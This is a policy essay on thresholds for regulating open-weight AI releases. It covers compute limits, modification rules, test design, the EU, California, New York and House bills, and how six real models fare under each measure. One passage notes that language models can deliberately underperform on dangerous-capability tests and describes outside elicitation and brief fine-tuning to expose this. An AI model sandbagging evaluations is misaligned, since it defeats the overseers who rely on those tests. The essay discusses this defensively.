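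A third of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $2.3 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. If another company trains the model further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the cumulative total rises to 1.17 × 10^25, above the EU's line, but the addition is only 21% of the original compute. DeepSeek isn't responsible for the other company's training, and under the one-third test the other company isn't responsible either. The Commission could still find the change significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

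Several companies could also build on one another's work. If each of four adds 30% to the compute of the version before it, the last model has 2.9 times the original compute, yet no company has exceeded the one-third threshold. A clause would close both gaps if it added up successive modifications and made whoever publishes the result responsible for the total.

California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed compute cutoff for fine-tuning. It would have covered a fine-tuned model if the starting model was already covered and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. By Pistillo and Villalobos's reading, extending a model that began below the threshold would apparently not have brought it under the bill.

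The one-third test suits duties such as documenting new training data, but it is a poor indicator of danger. The Commission expects few modifications to meet it for now, and the fine-tuning that restored filtered biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* used less than a thousandth of the original compute. A much lower fraction would catch such changes, but also thousands of harmless ones, so the original release decision has to allow for modifications that need little compute.

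### Who picks the test

Rules based on test results have a different weakness, which is that a developer that needs a low score can choose whichever test its model does worst on. To remove that choice, the regulator can assign an outside tester and fix the number of attempts, the tools and the reasoning budget before anyone sees a result. The tester should examine the exact weights the developer intends to publish. Comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested file with one of the released file would show whether the developer had substituted another version.

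It is better for a rule to specify who tests a model and how than to specify the questions, because questions leak and become too easy. But consistent outside testing may take time to establish. In 2025 the European Commission expected evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first, and said its AI Office might develop a common approach.

The temptation to cheat and the chance of being caught differ from measure to measure. Training compute leaves records with cloud companies, chip suppliers and electricity providers. A regulator could collect those records directly, much as the French economists used payroll data to check declared headcounts. A company with its own data centre would be harder to check, but its chip and power suppliers would still have records. Parameter count is visible once the weights are released, so lying about it is mostly pointless.

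A low score on a dangerous-capability test may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough, and the score alone does not show which. Experiments have also shown that language models can deliberately underperform on such tests.

One answer is outside elicitation, in which a separate team tries to raise the score, ideally with a bonus for beating the developer's result. Testers can also fine-tune the model briefly on similar tasks. If the ability was there but hidden, the score should jump after very little training. A jump might also mean that the model learned quickly, but for open weights that is just as worrying.

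A fine for misreporting deters a developer only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the developer gains. If a false report saves $2 million and the regulator catches one in five false reports, the fine has to be more than $10 million. The French tax returns show the effect of having no fine. Even with fines, outside checks are still needed before release.

### The gain from staying just below

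A rule can also reduce the incentive to stay below the threshold by changing the consequences of crossing it. Suppose each 10^23 FLOP of training adds $100,000 to a model's value, and a developer plans a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. Cutting the run to 10^25 FLOP would cost the developer $500,000.

Under a sharp limit, every model above 10^25 FLOP faces the full duties, which cost $2 million in this example. The developer gains $1.5 million by cutting its training run to 10^25 FLOP. Any developer planning a run between 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would do the same, leaving a gap just above the limit like the gap in French firm sizes above 50 employees.

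A sliding scale adds duties gradually as training compute increases. If the cost of compliance rises linearly from zero at 10^25 FLOP to $2 million at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer in the example would pay only $100,000. Shortening the training run to avoid that cost would leave it $400,000 worse off.

A rebuttable presumption applies the full duties unless the developer shows that its model is harmless. Suppose the duties cost $2 million, cutting the training run to stay below the threshold costs $500,000, and contesting the presumption costs $300,000. Suppose also that a challenge succeeds 80% of the time for a harmless model but only 10% of the time for a dangerous one. The developer of a harmless model can expect to pay $700,000 if it contests the presumption, so cutting the run saves it only $200,000. The developer of a dangerous model does better to accept the duties than to contest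 them, and cutting the run saves it $1.5 million.

| Rule | Gain from cutting the run: harmless model | Gain from cutting the run: dangerous model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp limit | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Sliding scale | −$0.4 million | −$0.4 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | $0.2 million | $1.5 million |
| Rebuttable presumption, with a 60% chance that a dangerous model below the line faces the full duties anyway | $0.2 million | $0.3 million |

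The numbers in the example are invented, but they illustrate a flaw in a presumption that applies only to models above the threshold. Being able to contest the presumption helps developers who can show that their models are not dangerous, but the others have as much reason as before to stay below the threshold. The EU also lets the regulator designate models below the threshold, which corrects the flaw if the regulator finds enough of the dangerous ones. In the example, a 75% chance of designation removes the gain from staying below. In practice, contesting the presumption also brings less benefit in the EU, because a developer has to meet the duties while the European Commission considers its arguments.

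The sliding scale does best in the table, but regulators can't use one for steps that a developer either takes or doesn't, such as running a laboratory trial or publishing a model's weights. A scale can set how long a model must stay hosted before release, or how many hours outside testers spend on it.

Developers would have a much stronger incentive to stay below the threshold if crossing it led to a ban on publication. If publishing the weights is worth $20 million to a developer, then at the same $100,000 per 10^23 FLOP, the developer would gain by cutting a planned run of almost 3 × 10^25 FLOP to 10^25. A compute limit that triggers only a test gives developers far less reason to cut their runs, especially if they expect to pass.

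## Combining several measures in one rule

A rule combines two measures if it uses a compute limit only to decide which models to test, since a model must exceed the limit and then do badly on the test to be restricted. Other rules can restrict a model that meets either of two conditions, or only a model that meets both at once.

### Both, either, or a filter first

Suppose developers want to publish 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute filter sends 8 of the dangerous models and 92 harmless ones to testers, who flag 7 of the dangerous models and 5 of the harmless ones. The rule has wrongly restricted five harmless models and wrongly cleared three dangerous ones, two because the filter didn't send them for testing and one because the testers didn't flag it.

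If a rule restricts only models that meet both conditions, testing the 100 models above the compute limit gives the same result as testing all 1,000, because a model below the limit would not be restricted whatever its test showed. Checking compute first therefore saves 900 tests. If either condition is enough for restriction, testers have to examine the 900 models below the limit.

The table compares these rules, assuming the tests are equally accurate above and below the compute limit. The last column counts a wrong restriction as 1 and a wrong clearance as 99, the same ratio as in the earlier example about published weights. It leaves out the cost of testing.

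| Rule | Models tested | Wrongly cleared | Wrongly restricted | Cost of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute alone | 0 | 2 | 92 | 290 |
| Tests alone | 1,000 | 1.25 | 54 | 178 |
| Either is enough | 900 | 0.25 | 141 | 166 |
| Filter, then tests | 100 | 3 | 5 | 302 |
| Same filter, perfect tests | 100 | 2 | 0 | 198 |
| Lower filter, then the original tests | 200 | 1.25 | 10 | 134 |

Only the version with perfect tests restricts fewer harmless models than the original filter-and-test rule, but the original rule's errors do the most harm. Even perfect tests can't find the two dangerous models that the filter misses, because those models are never tested. Lowering the filter's threshold until it catches all 10 dangerous models, along with 190 harmless ones, does more good than perfecting the tests but requires 100 extra tests.

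If wrongly clearing a hosted model is only nine times as bad as wrongly restricting it, perfect tests reduce the loss to 18, while the lower filter reduces it only to about 22. The two improvements reduce the loss equally when a wrong clearance is about 14 times as bad. A regulator of hosted models should therefore improve the tests first, while a regulator of open weights should usually start with the filter.

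In practice, tests are probably less accurate on the models that a compute filter misses, because those models are often small or specialised and most testers design their tests for large chatbots.

### The EU: a presumption with exceptions on both sides

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP or if the European Commission designates it on other grounds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists the grounds in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy used in training, benchmark results, and reach, for instance at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a risky model below the compute threshold.

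A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption, so compute mostly determines who has to make the case. The developer has to make it above 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission has to make it below that.

The reach criterion is nearly useless for deciding whether to release a model's weights. Nobody has to register to run a downloaded model, and the developer learns how popular it is only after release.

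A developer who publishes weights above the threshold takes on the extra duties and loses the open-source exemptions, but the Act doesn't forbid the release. Developers can't monitor open models after release, so the EU's voluntary Code of Practice encourages them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall can't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

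### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost condition would have exempted projects that cost less, but it would also have weakened the rule over time, because $100 million was buying more compute while the compute needed for any given capability was falling. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the effective threshold was already above 10^26. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026.

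SB 1047 is also the only one of these state bills that would have forbidden some releases. It would have barred developers from making a covered model publicly available, whether hosted or open, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. The compute and cost figures would only have determined which developers had to assess that risk.

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, dropped that ban. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Every developer of a covered model must publish a transparency report when it deploys one, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

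A revenue test is a reasonable way to decide which companies can afford the paperwork, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue can publish weights that are just as dangerous as those of a much larger company. Bommasani and colleagues had advised California against thresholds based on general properties of a company, and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with great influence. They also raised the opposite problem, that such thresholds can cover large companies that merely experiment with AI. SB 53 avoids this second problem because its compute threshold applies first.

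New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute threshold as California's law and divides developers in a similar way. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the main differences. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. It also requires large developers to keep their ownership details on file with the state.

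Neither law forbids an open-weight release above the threshold. Incident reporting is also less effective for open models, because a developer may never learn how someone used a downloaded copy.

California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes, according to JD Supra.

### The House proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It combined the 10^26 threshold with revenue thresholds of $50 million for any duties and $500 million for the heavier ones. A company with revenue below $50 million could have published a model of any size without any duties under the draft.

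The sponsors changed this in the bill they introduced in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Any developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report. Heavier duties would depend on revenue and AI spending together, both measured over three years:

| Group | Revenue | AI spending | Main added duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Risk framework, yearly audit, registration |
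| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

Requiring both conditions favours developers who give their models away. A company that spent $15 billion on AI over three years but earned only $4 billion would be exempt from outside verification, although its models could be among the strongest in the world.

The bill lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had hosted a model for months would therefore have to publish a new report if it released the weights. But it could publish both at the same time, which would leave outsiders no time to object before the release.

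The verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering both probability and size. This is essentially the comparison between p × H and (1 − p) × B from the beginning. When assessing the risks, they would ignore information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer apparently couldn't defend a release by pointing out that another chatbot gives the same answers, so one company's mistake wouldn't automatically justify another company's release.

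Under the bill, officials would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking better algorithms into account, but could only raise them. This is a flaw because a threshold aimed at a known danger needs to fall as training becomes more efficient. A different federal bill, from 2025, allowed for a new definition, but Congress would have had to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update.

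The provision closest to a ban in the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model above the threshold after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing it would require a new finding. If the Secretary failed to renew an order, the developer could publish the weights the next day, and no later order could undo the release. The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties in this area, which would affect the California and New York laws.

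Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

### Six models under five measures

The measures give very different results for real models. The table uses the EU's compute threshold, the 10-billion-parameter limit from NTIA's report, and an invented limit of 55% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores come from DeepSeek's and OpenAI's own reports. The last column compares each model with the open models available when it came out.

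| Model | 10^25 FLOP | 10 billion parameters | 55% on GPQA Diamond | Dangerous-capability tests | Best open model at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Above | Above | Below (51%) | Meta reported no significant uplift | Above |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Below | Above | Above (59%) | None published at release | Above |
| R1's 32B student | Below | Above | Above (62%) | None published at release | Below R1 |
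| gpt-oss-120b | Below | Above | Above (80%) | Below OpenAI's "High" level | Slightly above in biology |
| ESM3, largest version | Below | Above | Can't take the test | Needs tests for protein models | Needs a protein model as reference |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Below | Below | Can't take the test | Weapons tests don't apply | Needs an image generator as reference |

The compute measure covers only Llama, which has the lowest score of the four language models. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher with less than a tenth of Llama's compute, thanks to better methods. None of the six models reaches 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California, New York and the House bill, so those rules would have required nothing from the developers on account of these models.

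The 32B student model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 stays below the compute threshold because the compute used to train R1 isn't counted. It also passes the comparison with open models because DeepSeek released R1, which is larger and stronger, at the same time. But far more people can run the student than can run R1. Only the science test and the parameter limit flag the student, and the parameter limit also flags nearly every other model.

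OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b illustrates how a filter and tests can work together. Its training took 2.1 million GPU hours, or at most about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 operations a second per GPU, so it probably falls below the EU's compute threshold. A filter based on a general score would have flagged it for testing, and OpenAI's tests of a maliciously fine-tuned version supported its release. Whether it exceeded a parameter threshold could depend on which parameters were counted, because it has about 117 billion in total but only about 5 billion active.

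ESM3 and Stable Diffusion 3 need rules for their own fields. Even the old American threshold for biological models would have applied only to the larger, hosted versions of ESM3. None of the five measures would restrict Stable Diffusion 3, and changing the limits on compute or science-test scores would not help, because the danger comes from the kind of pictures a model can make.

A regulator could catch more of these models by joining several easily checked measures with "or" at the first stage. High compute, a high general score or training on biological data would each be enough to send a model for testing. This rule would select five of the six models but require more tests. Image generators would need their own trigger and test.

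### Acting without a published measure

Governments can also judge models one at a time, without announcing a threshold. In June 2026, the US government issued an export directive naming two Anthropic models. The Next Web describes it as the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. Anthropic couldn't enforce a rule about users' nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models became available again on 1 July, less than three weeks later.

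Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said the same capability was widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is an argument about marginal risk. There was no published standard, so nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had considered it.

The wider federal testing framework has the same problem. An executive order that month set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration has refused to release information about the framework. A developer preparing an open release therefore can't look up which result would count against the model.

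Senators are considering a broader power that would let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe, according to a Reuters report on the draft bill relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

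If officials weigh several measures case by case, a developer can't stop just below a known threshold, and officials can respond to dangers that the law doesn't name. But developers lose the ability to plan. A company about to spend $70 million on a training run can't know whether it will be allowed to publish the result, and a competitor will wonder why officials stopped one model and not another. A court asked to review the decision also needs a standard to judge it by.

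Secrecy also works poorly for open weights. The government can order a hosted model switched off with immediate effect, as the June directive showed, but an order that arrives after the weights are published does almost nothing. The government would therefore have to judge every worrying model before release, which it can do only if developers know which models to submit.

Publishing a numerical threshold doesn't guarantee compliance either. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI policy under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and very few decided they were. A better compromise would resemble tax auditing, in which authorities publish the rules but don't say whose returns they will check. An AI regulator could publish which models need testing and what result would block a release, while keeping the test questions secret and testing some models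 below the threshold. It could also keep the power to designate other models, as the EU does, provided it had to give reasons.

### What the main camps want

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't use training compute alone, and that its best use, if any, is as a cheap first filter. They want the measure to match the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to prevent misuse would use results from tests of the relevant capability, though they doubt that regulators can yet tell which tests to trust. They also want governments to be able to replace a measure, not just change its threshold.

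This is close to the position of those who defend compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, who also want tests to decide what happens to the models a compute filter picks out. In the more than 60 responses to a draft of the California report, some respondents called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, but all acknowledged serious flaws. The main disagreement is over how low to set the filter and what else should trigger a test. SB 53 follows the advice only in part. It uses compute and revenue to determine which duties apply, but lets each developer decide in its own framework what a bad test result should lead to.

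Özcan and colleagues would change both the measures and the possible outcomes. They propose opening a model in proportion to how well its developer has demonstrated its safety. Most models could remain fully open. A model that exceeds a safety threshold but is valuable to science could be shared only with vetted researchers, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data, or researchers could use it in a closed environment without direct access to the weights.

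Vetted downloads and access in a closed environment give a regulator options between full release and refusal, which would make wrong restrictions less harmful. But vetted downloads are risky because a single leak is as irreversible as publication. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and the weights were circulating publicly within about a week. A closed environment is safer, but it rules out some of the research that people want open weights for.

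The dispute intensified after Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, asked the US government in an open letter not to restrict open weights. Anthropic didn't sign, but in a statement that month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants to require tests for cyberattack, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. Less capable models would be exempt.

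Amodei disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone produce a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Amodei proposes settling the question by testing each model. Tests of a model's abilities can't show how fast a country could make and distribute vaccines, so answering the question would also require other evidence.

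Critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. It also notes that the Trump administration adviser David Sacks is among those who warn of regulatory capture, meaning rules that entrench the largest companies. Exempting weaker models would protect students and most startups, but not a company like Moonshot, whose open models compete directly with Anthropic's. That makes it very important for someone other than the leading laboratories to choose and run the tests.

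Amodei's proposal also needs a way to decide which models are "sufficiently capable" to be tested. The statement specifies neither a measure nor a threshold. If Congress used the 10^26 threshold from its current bills, the rule would probably not cover Kimi K3, the model that prompted the debate.
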